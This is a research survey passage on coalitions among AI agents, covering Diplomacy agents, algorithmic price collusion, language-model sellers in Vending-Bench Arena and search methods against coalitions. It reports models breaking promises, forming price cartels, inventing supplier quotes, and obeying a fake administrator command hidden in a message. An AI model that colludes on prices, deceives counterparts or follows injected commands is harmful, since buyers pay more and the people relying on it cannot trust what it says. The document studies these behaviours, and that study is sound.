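In full-press Diplomacy, the standard game, players also talk privately before each set of orders, and nothing they say is binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, the first agent to play this version at a human level. Cicero combines a planner like the one in Diplodocus with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained on messages from 40,408 online games.

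Cicero predicts what every player will do, given the board and its own conversations. Its planner then chooses an action for Cicero and, from the actions its conversation partner is likely to take, the one that would help Cicero most. The language model writes a message that fits both actions, and filters remove messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or reveal too much. Cicero repeats this process whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays its latest plan when the turn ends. Its messages are therefore mostly honest when written, but the plan may change afterwards.

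Ann and Ben can agree on an attack in a conversation that Cicero never sees. The coin game is a simplified example of how Cicero accounts for this. Suppose Cicero's separate predictions for Ann and Ben give two heads a probability of 64% and two tails 4%, while a second model, trained on the combined moves of human players, gives them 80% and 20%. Cicero draws 1,000 combinations from its separate predictions and weights each by the second model's probability divided by the original one. Two heads then count 1.25 times, two tails count five times, and mismatches count for nothing. This lets Cicero prepare for a secret alliance if it resembles alliances in human games.

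Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, which left its 82 opponents an average of 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The players did not know that one of them was a program, so again they had no reason to unite against it. They had only five minutes a turn to negotiate, which left little time for detailed plans.

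Cicero's messages may have contributed little to these results. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports on 24 games with human players, who spent more than 200 hours playing. Cicero won 20 of the games, according to the USC Information Sciences Institute. In some games the researchers blocked its messages or restricted them to basic strategic information, and its score did not change significantly. They also found Cicero less deceptive and less persuasive than the humans, and harder to persuade.

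One of the researchers called Cicero's messages "garbage" that did not reflect what it was doing. In Bakhtin and colleagues' own test, however, experts judged 93% of the messages consistent with Cicero's plan. Both may be right, because the experts rated messages in 126 separate situations, and in a real game the plan can change several times before the turn ends.

Each condition had so few games that a moderate benefit from talking could have gone undetected. Cicero can also form alliances without talking, by supporting Ben's attack and seeing whether he returns the favour, as players do in no-press games. The restricted games therefore show that Cicero didn't need much conversation to win, but not that it could win without cooperation. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* concludes that humans were still better than AI at persuasion and at seeing through deception.

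### Agreements and betrayals

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) measured the value of agreements in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*. They stopped training an existing no-press agent, then let some copies of it make contracts with each other about the next turn. All seven players kept the same underlying policy and differed only in whether they could coordinate.

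The agents can negotiate two kinds of contract. Under a peace contract, neither player may attack the other's units or centres. A full contract fixes every order both players will give. The agents simulate the next turn with and without a contract. To find one that benefits both sides in a balanced way, they use the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains over having no deal.

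Across 10,000 games, negotiators won up to 1.56 times as often as silent players with peace contracts and up to 2.49 times as often with full contracts. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators. If the figure of 2.49 comes from games with six negotiators, as this trend suggests, and every game has one winner, the silent player won about 6.3% of those games, compared with an equal share of 14.3%.

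This comes close to the missing Monopoly experiment. The silent agent's policy stays the same, its co-players start to coordinate, and its win rate falls by more than half. The negotiators were not trying to harm it in particular, and simply made their deals with each other. (Independent learners often fail to discover alliances, as the Gifting game showed, but here the researchers built the negotiation in.)

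These contracts were binding, unlike agreements in Diplomacy. Kramár and colleagues therefore added deviators, which sign contracts and may then break them. A simple deviator ignores what it has signed. A conditional deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract and picks its own best move accordingly. It knows from the contract where the partner's units will be, which helps it attack. Conditional deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

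The researchers tried two defences. One kind of agent refuses all further deals with a player that has broken a contract. This greatly reduced the deviators' advantage, and in some line-ups reversed it. The other kind, the sanctioning agent, punishes the deviator for the rest of the game. If $V_i$ is its own estimated chance of winning and $V_j$ is the deviator's, it chooses moves to maximise

$$V_i - \alpha V_j$$

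With $\alpha = 1$, the value used in the experiments, a sanctioning agent would accept a drop of two percentage points in its own chance of winning to lower the deviator's by three. When most of the players were sanctioning agents, they won more often than deviators did.

Kramár and colleagues tuned a cleverer deviator to keep its contracts until the gain from a betrayal was large and the other players were too weak to retaliate. They tested each setting in more than 40,000 games against six sanctioning agents.

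| Best tuned deviator | Peace contracts | Full contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Win rate in those games | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Overall advantage in wins over a sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Punishment thus removed nearly all of the gain from breaking agreements. It may not last, however, because punishing others leaves the punisher worse off, and agents that kept learning might stop doing it. Kramár and colleagues found that the sanctioning population was only near an equilibrium. The defence also works only if everyone can see a breach, which is easy when orders become public every turn. It doesn't protect the silent player, whom an alliance harms more when its members keep their promises.

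### Language models at the table

General-purpose language models can now play full-press Diplomacy without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Games ended by the game year 1925. Scores combined how long a player survived and how many centres it held, with a bonus for an early win. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2 at 40.6, and the smallest models scored around 30. The margins of error were about three points at the top, so the order of the leaders is uncertain.

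This design fixes the opponents to make scores comparable, so it provides little evidence about how results depend on the mix of models. The mix may matter, since Kimi-K2 sent aggressive messages to weaker models but was much more restrained with stronger ones. Every, an online publication, has also pitted a dozen models against each other.

Duffy and colleagues had the models rate their relationships on a scale from enemy to ally. For every model except Claude Opus 4, these relationships worsened as it gained centres. The other players stayed friendly towards o3 even when it had a large army, but this may have held it back. o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points (p = 0.021) without messages, but by only 0.65 points (p = 0.79) when they could talk. The researchers suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies. This is plausible, but judging by the p-values, the two gaps differ by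 less than one standard error, so the difference could easily be chance.

The study also measured how often four models broke their promises, using eight games for each. The rates ranged from 35.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2, and depended heavily on what a model had promised.

| Promises broken | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To stay neutral | 10.4% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 29.9% |
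| Not to attack the other player | 18.9% | 34.1% | 28.7% | 49.3% |
| To join an attack | 59.8% | 62.3% | 78.1% | 61.6% |
| To support a unit | 65.8% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 71.8% |

Kimi-K2 promised far more joint attacks than Gemini-2.5-Flash, but this explains little of the difference in how often they broke their promises. If Kimi-K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

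Duffy and colleagues call these broken promises betrayals and suggest that the models drop the commitments that would limit them most. Incompetence could also produce much of this pattern. A model can stay neutral by doing nothing, but supporting a unit requires a precise order, and the models often got support orders wrong. The game engine rejected 6% to 14% of their orders overall. The method counts a failure to act as a broken promise, so it cannot distinguish a lie from a mistake. Another language model judged the messages, and repeated judgements of the same 50 messages agreed 84% of the time.

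Changing a language model's instructions can also change how it plays. Devstral-Small, playing as France, won three games out of ten with the basic prompt and nine out of ten when told to attack constantly. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that prompts can turn a language model from a cooperative negotiator into an adversarial one without retraining. An agent that has learned to play with six language models could therefore face an alliance of all six after someone edits a prompt.

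Duffy and colleagues came close to testing such a coalition. They set up a position in which all six other powers, played by Mistral-Small, regarded Turkey as an enemy. Various models then played Turkey and had one round of negotiation to change a power's view, with 20 trials for each method of persuasion. Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy achieved very little. Lies worked 11% of the time, and a fake administrator's command hidden in a message worked 31% of the time. An attempt counted as a success if a power rated Turkey as better than an enemy, so that power may still have attacked on the next turn.

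## Price agreements between sellers in simulated markets

When two sellers keep their prices high, buyers bear the cost, whereas an alliance between two Diplomacy players hurts other players. In most simulations, the buyers are just a formula that turns prices into sales. The trained agent in most of the earlier games was an outsider facing a coalition, but a pricing program can be a member of one, and it may lose its advantage when its partner changes.

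### A repeated pricing game

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two pricing programs compete in the same simulated market over and over. In each period, both programs see the two prices from the period before and then choose new ones simultaneously. Each buyer buys from one of the sellers or buys nothing. The share of buyers who choose seller $i$ is

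$$q_i \;=\; \frac{e^{(a_i-p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_j e^{(a_j-p_j)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

where $p_i$ is the seller's price, $a_i$ is the quality of its product, $a_0$ is the appeal of buying nothing, and $\mu$ measures how different the products seem to buyers. In the basic version, each unit costs $1 to supply (treating the model's units as dollars), both products have quality 2, $a_0$ is 0 and $\mu$ is 1/4.

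If the sellers met only once, the Nash equilibrium would be for both to charge about $1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about $1.92. The formula gives these profits per potential buyer:

| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit | Buyers who buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both $1.47 | $0.223 | $0.223 | 6% |
| Both $1.92 | $0.337 | $0.337 | 27% |
| First $1.66, second $1.92 | $0.412 | $0.201 | 16% |

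Both sellers earn more at $1.92 than at $1.47, but each would earn even more by cutting its own price to $1.66 while the other stayed at $1.92. High prices can therefore last only if cutting its price reduces a seller's later profits. Calvano and colleagues follow economists in calling high prices collusion only when the sellers also have a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes it worthwhile to keep prices up.

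Both programs use Q-learning. Each has a table with a row for every pair of prices it might have seen in the last period and a column for every price it could charge now. With 15 possible prices, that makes 225 rows and 3,375 entries. An entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the seller's total future profit if it charges price $a$ after seeing prices $s$. After each period, the seller updates the entry it has just used:

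$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit the seller has just made, $s'$ is the new pair of prices, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\delta$ is how much next period's profit counts relative to this period's. Calvano and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.95, and $\alpha$ to 0.15 in their main experiment. If an entry is 5, the seller earns $0.34, and the best entry in the next row is 6, the new value is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.34 + 0.95 × 6), or about 5.16.

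A seller sometimes picks a price at random, because it would learn little about the other prices if it always picked the one with the highest estimate. In the main experiment, the probability of a random choice fell from 67% after 100,000 periods to 2% after a million.

Because both programs are learning at once, nothing guarantees that either will settle on a stable policy. Nearly all of them did, although it took an average of 850,000 periods at moderate settings. To measure how far the sellers got, the researchers compared their average profit $\bar\pi$ with the profit in the one-shot equilibrium, $\pi^N$, and under monopoly pricing, $\pi^M$:

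$$\Delta \;=\; \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

This profit gain is 0% for fully competitive sellers and 100% for perfect colluders. It ranged from 70% to 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration settings and was 85% in the main experiment, or about $0.32 per potential buyer. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. The programs exchanged no messages and had no instructions to collude or description of how demand worked.

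### How the sellers punish a price cut

To find out why the sellers kept their prices high, Calvano and colleagues waited until a pair had settled down, then forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller retaliated by cutting its own price in the next period. If both had been charging $1.78, for example, it cut its price to about $1.54, whether the forced cut had been large or small. The two then raised their prices gradually, usually returning to their original levels within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and in the $1.78 example it reduced the seller's discounted profits by 3% to 4% on average.

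After a seller was forced to cut its price slightly, it lowered the price further in the next period, although its rival's price had still been high. Calvano and colleagues take this as a sign that the seller anticipated the punishment. A system that merely drifted back to its usual prices after a disturbance would not be expected to move further from them first.

Calvano and colleagues also removed the conditions that make punishment possible or worthwhile. Sellers that couldn't remember past prices had only modest profit gains. When sellers cared much less about the future ($\delta$ = 0.35), the gain fell to 16%, and up to 12% could come from rounding, because the exact competitive price was not among the 15 available. These tests matter because high prices can also result from poor learning. They point to Waltman and Kaymak (2008), whose Q-learning firms restricted output even more when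 they had no memory and did not care about the future, which looks more like a failure to optimise than collusion.

The choice of available prices may have made high profits easier to reach. The 15 prices ran from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, so even a seller choosing at random would usually charge more than the competitive price. When Calvano and colleagues repeated the experiment with the lowest price just below cost, the profit gain was lower but still above 60%.

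In about half the sessions, the final policies were a Nash equilibrium. In the rest, sellers usually could have earned only slightly more by responding better to each other. So a cleverer rival could not earn much more against one of these sellers than its existing partner did. But the seller could still lose profit, because a rival that fails to cooperate can make both worse off.

### A partner the seller has not met

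Firms would probably train a pricing program in a simulator before using it, and the program would then face a different rival in the market. After training pairs of sellers together, Calvano and colleagues matched them with new partners, turned off random exploration and let them keep learning. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, which cut actual profit by about 23%. The gain then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

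Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, made this their main test. They trained many pairs of Q-learning sellers in the same kind of market, with 20 possible prices. They then took one seller from each of two pairs that differed only in the random seed used in training, gave them a random starting position and let them play each other. The partner was the only change from training, with the same costs, demand and learning method.

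| Test | Profit gain with training partner | At first with a new partner | After further play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues, still learning | 85% | About 20% | Somewhat below 85% |
| Eschenbaum and colleagues, policies fixed | 70% to 87% | About zero | About zero |
| Eschenbaum and colleagues, still learning | 70% to 87% | Above zero | Relatively high |

With fixed policies, the sellers played the one-shot equilibrium on average, however long they played. Collusion returned only if they continued learning. Eschenbaum and colleagues thought this would take too long to be practical in a real market, while Calvano and colleagues described the recovery as quite rapid. Both descriptions are fair. At one price change every five minutes, 850,000 periods would last about eight years, and a tenth of that would still be almost ten months.

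Two pairs of sellers can reach the same price and still be unable to work together. In the invented example below, both pairs settle at $1.80 but return to it in different ways after a disturbance.

| Last period's prices | A seller from pair 1 charges | A seller from pair 2 charges |
|---|---|---|
| Both $1.80 | $1.80 | $1.80 |
| Both $1.50 | $1.80 | $1.60 |
| Both $1.60 | $1.50 | $1.80 |
| Anything else | $1.50 | $1.60 |

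Whatever the starting prices, two sellers from pair 1 return to $1.80, usually by way of $1.50, and two from pair 2 do so by way of $1.60. But if a seller from pair 1 plays one from pair 2, they charge $1.50 and $1.60 respectively and stay there forever, since neither policy raises its price after that combination. They could stay at $1.80 only if they started there.

Eschenbaum and colleagues found the same thing in their trained policies by tracing where each pair of policies would go from every possible combination of prices. Pairs that had settled on the same high prices punished price cuts differently and took different routes back to those prices. Some could return from any disturbance, while others could get stuck at other prices. The mixed pairs they traced had several possible end points, none of which was the collusive price that both sellers had reached in training. Similarly,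 DORA agents in Diplomacy did badly among copies trained with a different seed.

In another test, the new rival also had different costs from the training partner. The average profit gain fell by 72%, a smaller drop than with a new rival whose costs were the same as the training partner's. The drop was smaller mainly because the lower-cost seller kept a large profit gain, so it is not evidence that the two sellers were cooperating well.

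Eschenbaum and colleagues also found a way to keep prices high when sellers were matched with new partners. They let each seller see only its own last price, which left it less information to overfit to. Where costs were relatively high, the sellers still learned to charge high prices in training, and did almost exactly as well with sellers they hadn't trained with. But sellers that can't see a rival's price can't react to a price cut, so these high prices may not count as collusion in Calvano and colleagues' sense. Eschenbaum and colleagues themselves call the result "seemingly-collusive".

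### Would it happen in a real market?

The first argument against expecting such collusion in real markets is the cost of learning it. A seller that chooses prices at random for hundreds of thousands of periods loses money throughout if random prices earn less than competitive ones. *Beyond Human Intervention* argues that in many industries this would bankrupt the firm or at least get its managers fired. Training in a simulator avoids these losses, but the seller then enters a market with competitors it did not train against, and Eschenbaum and colleagues' result applies.

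Another objection is that real firms may not use this kind of algorithm. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, finds little evidence that Q-learning is important or widespread in pricing. It also describes research in which Q-learning sellers that explored enough did not collude at all. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) adds that researchers have often concentrated on particular algorithms in particular market models, and that prices above the competitive level should not be equated with collusion. (It nevertheless uses "algorithmic collusion" for any such prices, as much of the field does, so two papers can disagree about collusion without disagreeing about what happened to prices.)

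Learning can be faster than it was in these experiments. Q-learning, which Calvano and colleagues chose partly because it is simple to analyse, updates one table entry at a time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tests more advanced algorithms in the same market and finds that in some runs they learn to collude much faster, with each seller's policy a best response to the other's. It also explains that random exploration delays collusion because a rival that prices at random will not punish a price cut. The best response is then to ignore the rival's past behaviour and charge whatever earns most now. Sellers can discover the benefits of cooperation only once their rivals start responding to them.

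Some evidence also comes from real markets. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* cites research on German petrol stations, where collusion took a couple of years to develop after they adopted pricing algorithms, about as long as it took human sellers in another study. This suggests that algorithmic collusion can occur outside a simulator. It doesn't show that a fixed policy could collude with a stranger, because petrol stations can keep adjusting their prices while they compete with the same neighbours.

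Eschenbaum and colleagues think the main danger may be what firms do before their pricing programs interact. Competitors could make their programs' policies compatible by agreeing on the general design, such as which prices a program can see, even if they train the programs separately. They might not need an agreement if the industry already shared a view of how to build such programs. Firms that buy pricing services from the same supplier raise a similar concern. If this is right, regulators who look only at how prices move in the market could miss the earlier coordination.

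### Language models as sellers

A firm that sets prices with a general-purpose language model can skip the long period of random experiments, because the model can already reason about prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had such models set prices in simulated markets with a few sellers. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions substantially affected how high the prices went.

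Some later experiments concern other forms of coordination. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a market in which language models ran firms selling several products and decided how much of each to supply. Given a memory of earlier rounds and a goal of making profits, the firms divided the market without messaging each other, so that each specialised in certain products. *Institutional AI* also describes a study by Affonso (2026) in which a platform and its sellers separately learned to exploit biases in AI shopping assistants, which left customers worse off without any agreement between the platform and sellers.

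These results weaken the objection that learning takes too long, but they don't show how well a model would cooperate with an unfamiliar one. Two firms that use the same language model may cooperate more easily than two independently trained Q-learners, because both sellers learned the same habits from the same text. That would resemble Eschenbaum and colleagues' case of a common design. Firms with different models would have to rely on whatever the models share, or talk to each other.

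### A vending machine with and without rivals

In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs, a language model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The model orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers are adversarial, and the headline score is the average of five runs. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that each model starts with $500, exchanges 3,000 to 6,000 messages in a run, and is scored only on its final bank balance.

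In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, so they could agree on prices. This is impossible in the solo test, which has no competitors. Although these are general-purpose models rather than agents trained against fixed opponents in this game, the two versions show that a test without other players can miss collusion.

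The July 2026 results differ between the two tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance when working alone, at $11,181.87. TechFeed gives final Arena balances of about $7,400 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Some press reports combined the two tests. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), for example, says that Opus 5 won the competition with a profit of $11,182, but that figure is its average balance from the solo test.

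Opus 5's lower balance in the Arena doesn't show how much its rivals took from it. The three machines at one location gained about $16,100 in total, finishing with about $17,600. That gain was about 50% more than the $10,700 or so that Opus 5, the best solo model, made alone, so the machines were not simply dividing a fixed amount of profit. GPT-5.6 Sol led Opus 5 by only about 6%. Without knowing how much balances vary from run to run, it is hard to say whether Sol competed better or was just luckier.

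### Price floors and broken truces

In one case, Sol proposed a price floor and then broke it. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted by Reece (2026), all three models were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15, and promised that they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. Once the others agreed, Sol lowered its own price to $2.14.

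Suppose 300 customers want a drink and always choose the cheapest machine. If all three sellers charged $2.15, each would serve 100 customers and make a $65 profit. If Sol alone cut its price to $2.14 and had enough stock, it would serve all 300 and make $192, while the others would make nothing. Real customers are less sensitive to a single cent, and the simulated ones may be too, but the Q-learning sellers had the same incentive to undercut each other. They had learned over hundreds of thousands of periods that price cuts lead to retaliation. In the Arena, a model can make a promise before its rivals have any evidence that it will keep it.

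TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Andon Labs counted 11 broken truces for Opus 5 across all runs, two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. These counts would be easier to interpret alongside the number of truces each model had joined, since breaking 11 out of 12 would suggest something very different from breaking 11 out of 100. Opus 5 also invented competing quotes when bargaining with suppliers, which it could have done without any rival machines.

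The number of broken truces shows how far rivals can trust a model, while the number and duration of price agreements would show how much the models colluded. Shoppers pay more when sellers keep a price agreement, so a model that joins many cartels and honours them all may harm buyers more than one that joins and immediately undercuts. Kimi K3's low balance could mean that it kept its prices up while others undercut it, or that it was worse at running the business. Repeating the game with email turned off would help to separate these explanations.

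Models also formed cartels in earlier versions of the Arena. In February 2026, according to Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded three rivals, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than its predecessors did. The company judged the model better aligned than they were but worse at running the business, both alone and in the Arena.

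That improvement did not carry over to Claude Fable 5. When Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to start a price-fixing scheme, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. It also planned to make one competitor a dependent wholesale customer so it could control that competitor's prices. In Andon Labs' separate internal business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. The difference is suggestive but uncertain, because a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally likely to form cartels.

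All these counts come from one company's simulations, and the set-up encourages bad behaviour. The models are scored only on the money they make, so a model gets no credit for paying refunds or refusing to join a cartel. They also face little penalty for breaking the rules. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 at one point identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and dividing up products. TechRepublic also warns that when the route for raising complaints is weak, an agent may learn that complaining changes nothing.

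The models knew more about their situation than real competitors might. According to TechFeed, they knew that the other sellers were AI systems, though human names hid which model ran each machine. Retail Systems reports that they also knew they were in a simulation. A model might give less weight to a price-fixing law when it believes that no real customer will pay the higher price. The Arena shows that these models can organise and break price agreements, but it is therefore a poor basis for estimating how often they would do so in a real business.

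## Training agents with varied and adapting co-players

The Q-learning sellers lost most of their extra profit with a partner from another training run, and DORA did badly among copies trained from a different random seed. Researchers have tried several ways to make agents less dependent on the co-players they trained with. Most of this work concerns unfamiliar co-players in general, and the same methods may not prepare an agent for co-players who work together.

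### Measuring dependence on a training partner

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a test called joint policy correlation. They train a pair of agents several times, changing only the random seed, and then pair every first player with every second player. Here are invented results for three training runs, with each entry giving the total points that a pair scores:

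| | Second player from run A | From run B | From run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player from run A | 30 | 18 | 24 |
| From run B | 21 | 33 | 15 |
| From run C | 12 | 30 | 27 |

The pairs on the diagonal trained together and average 30 points. The other six average 20. If $\bar D$ is the diagonal average and $\bar O$ the average of the rest, the proportional loss from a new partner is

$$R_- \;=\; \frac{\bar D-\bar O}{\bar D} \;=\; \frac{30-20}{30} \;\approx\; 33\%$$

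One mismatched pair scores 30 anyway, because two runs can arrive at compatible habits by luck.

Lanctot and colleagues used two-player grid games in which each agent sees only part of the map. In laser tag, an agent scores a point by tagging the other, which takes two hits with a beam and sends the victim back to a starting point. Being hit costs no points, so the agents' combined score is the number of tags they make. In gathering, they collect apples. In pathfind, both score when both have reached their destinations.

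| Game | Trained together | Trained separately | Loss | Loss with a pool of policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, larger map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | Below zero |

Losses in laser tag were worse on the larger map, where agents see a smaller part of their surroundings. Lanctot and colleagues presume that the other two games showed almost no loss because they require little coordination. Agents can therefore have a low loss in an undemanding game without being more adaptable.

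### Best responses to a growing pool

The last column comes from a form of policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the training method that Lanctot and colleagues propose. PSRO gives each player a pool of policies, starting with one that acts at random. For each player, it trains an approximate best response to the other players' pools and adds it to that player's pool. It then simulates games between all the policies, uses the scores to set how often each policy appears, and trains new best responses to that mixture.

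Rock-paper-scissors shows why old policies are worth keeping. An agent that trains only against its opponent's latest policy cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. PSRO keeps all three in the pool. If it then plays each a third of the time, which is the equilibrium, no new policy can beat that mixture on average. In larger games, training against an equilibrium alone leaves an agent unprepared for situations that equilibrium play never reaches. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every policy in the pool at least a small chance of being played.

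With ten policies for each player, the table of scores must cover 1,000 combinations for three players and ten million for seven. The researchers' practical version doesn't use the table and instead trains a fixed number of policies, or levels, in parallel. On the larger laser-tag map, three levels cut the loss from 71.7% to 24.6%, five to 15.6% and ten to 15.0%, so most of the benefit came with the first three. The agents scored about 7% less with their training partners than independent learners did. With agents they hadn't trained with, they scored 33% more than independent learners on the small map and nearly three times as much on the larger one.

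These grid games have two players, so no coalition could form against the agent. With three players, the method would train Ann's policies to maximise Ann's payoff and Ben's to maximise Ben's, then draw a policy for each independently. Even a very varied pool might therefore contain no pair that had learned to work together.

The researchers tested their method on three-player Leduc poker, but they measured safety by adding up how much each player could gain by changing its policy alone. That sum is zero at any Nash equilibrium, so it would be zero in Offense-Defense when Ann and Ben attack each other and the agent relaxes, even though the agent would lose 2β if they both attacked it instead.

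### Assuming that everyone is an enemy

A program that plans by looking ahead has to assume how the other players will move. Max^n search (1986) assumes that each player picks the move that maximizes its own score. *On Pruning Techniques for Multi-Player Games* (2000), by Nathan Sturtevant and Richard Korf, discusses a more pessimistic approach called paranoid search, which treats all the other players as one opponent trying to hurt the agent.

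Schadd and Winands, in *Best-Reply Search for Multi-Player Games* (2011), compare the two on a small example. With names added, the agent goes left or right, Ann replies, and the program estimates everyone's score:

| Agent's move | Ann's reply | Agent | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | A | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Left | B | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Right | C | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Right | D | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Under max^n, if the agent moves left, Ann chooses A because it gives her 2 rather than 1, and the agent gets 6. If the agent moves right, Ann gets 2 either way, so the agent might get 7 or 5. The agent therefore moves right if the program breaks ties in its favour and left if the program breaks them against it.

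In Schadd and Winands' version of paranoid search, the opponents try to minimise the agent's score minus their own combined score. This difference is −2 or −3 if the agent goes left, and −4 or 2 if it goes right. The agent assumes the worse result in each case, so it goes left. It assumes Ann will answer with B, which lowers her own score by one and the agent's by two, although a selfish player would not choose it.

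Paranoid search also has a computational advantage, whether or not its assumption is right. Because it treats the other players as a single opponent, it can make full use of alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot change its decision. If each player has $b$ possible moves, looking $d$ turns ahead without pruning means examining about $b^d$ positions. With $n$ players, paranoid search examines about $b^{d(n-1)/n}$ at best. For three players with 30 moves each, looking six turns ahead means examining 729 million positions without pruning and as few as 810,000 with paranoid search.

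So a paranoid program can win by searching further ahead, even if nobody is conspiring against it. In early matches, paranoid search beat max^n easily in Chinese checkers and by less in the card game Hearts, while the two performed equally well in Spades. Schadd and Winands attribute its successes in Chinese checkers and Hearts to greater lookahead. *Visualising Multiplayer Game Spaces* (2022) also reports that paranoid search does better in four-player chess, but it cites the opposite result for three-player Chinese checkers when the paranoid and max^n assumptions are built into Monte Carlo tree search. That result fits the lookahead explanation, because Monte Carlo tree search simulates many games and does not use alpha-beta pruning.

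Cohen-Solal (2026), in *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games*, tested one program at a time against max^n players in eight games, with ten seconds per move. A win counted as 100, a draw as 0 and a loss as −100. Paranoid search averaged −33.5 and max^n −32.7, but their scores differed more in some games. In Blokus, a tile-placing game, paranoid search scored −37 and max^n −47. In Quadrothello, a four-player version of Othello, paranoid search scored −81 and max^n −48. If there were no draws, paranoid search won fewer than one in ten games of Quadrothello, and max^n won about one in four.

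Paranoid search was ahead in six of the eight games, though only narrowly in some. The other two games were both based on Othello. Schadd and Winands's earlier analysis of Rolit, another multiplayer version of Othello, offers a possible explanation. They report that with three players on a small board, neither the first nor the second player can gain any points if the other two combine against them. A paranoid program that searches deeply enough may therefore evaluate every move as a loss and be unable to tell good moves from bad ones. They also note that paranoid estimates generally get more pessimistic as the search gets deeper.

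Best-reply search was proposed as a compromise in which only the opponent with the most damaging reply gets to move. In its original tests, it beat max^n in all three games and paranoid search in two. In Cohen-Solal's tests, however, an improved version averaged −32.6, about the same as the other two methods.

All the opponents in Cohen-Solal's experiment played for themselves. His results therefore show how much worse an agent does when it guards against a coalition that doesn't exist, but not how much better it would do against a real one. In the coin game, an agent that tosses fairly instead of always showing heads ends up 60 cents a round worse off while Ann and Ben play separately, and $1 a round better off if they both switch to always showing tails.

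### Hedging against a wrong model

An agent can also be trained on the assumption that opponents will only sometimes play like its training opponents. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) does this for two-player Texas hold 'em with a method called restricted Nash response. The method solves a modified game in which the opponent has to follow a fixed model with probability $p$ and can otherwise play however it likes. The solution is a best response to the model when $p=1$ and an equilibrium policy when $p=0$.

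The researchers prepared responses to several poker programs, including an early near-equilibrium program called PsOpti4. They then played each response against eight programs, including PsOpti4. Winnings are in thousandths of a small bet per hand (a player who always folds loses 750).

| Policy | Against PsOpti4 | Average against all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to PsOpti4 | +137 | −129 |
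| Restricted response to PsOpti4 | +85 | +43 |
| Near-equilibrium | +36 | +56 |

The best response even lost 231 a hand to A80, a failed experimental program that the right opponent could beat by more than 1,000 a hand. The restricted response kept 62% of the best response's winnings against PsOpti4 and did much better against the others. Johanson and colleagues found that an agent can usually become much safer by giving up a small part of its winnings.

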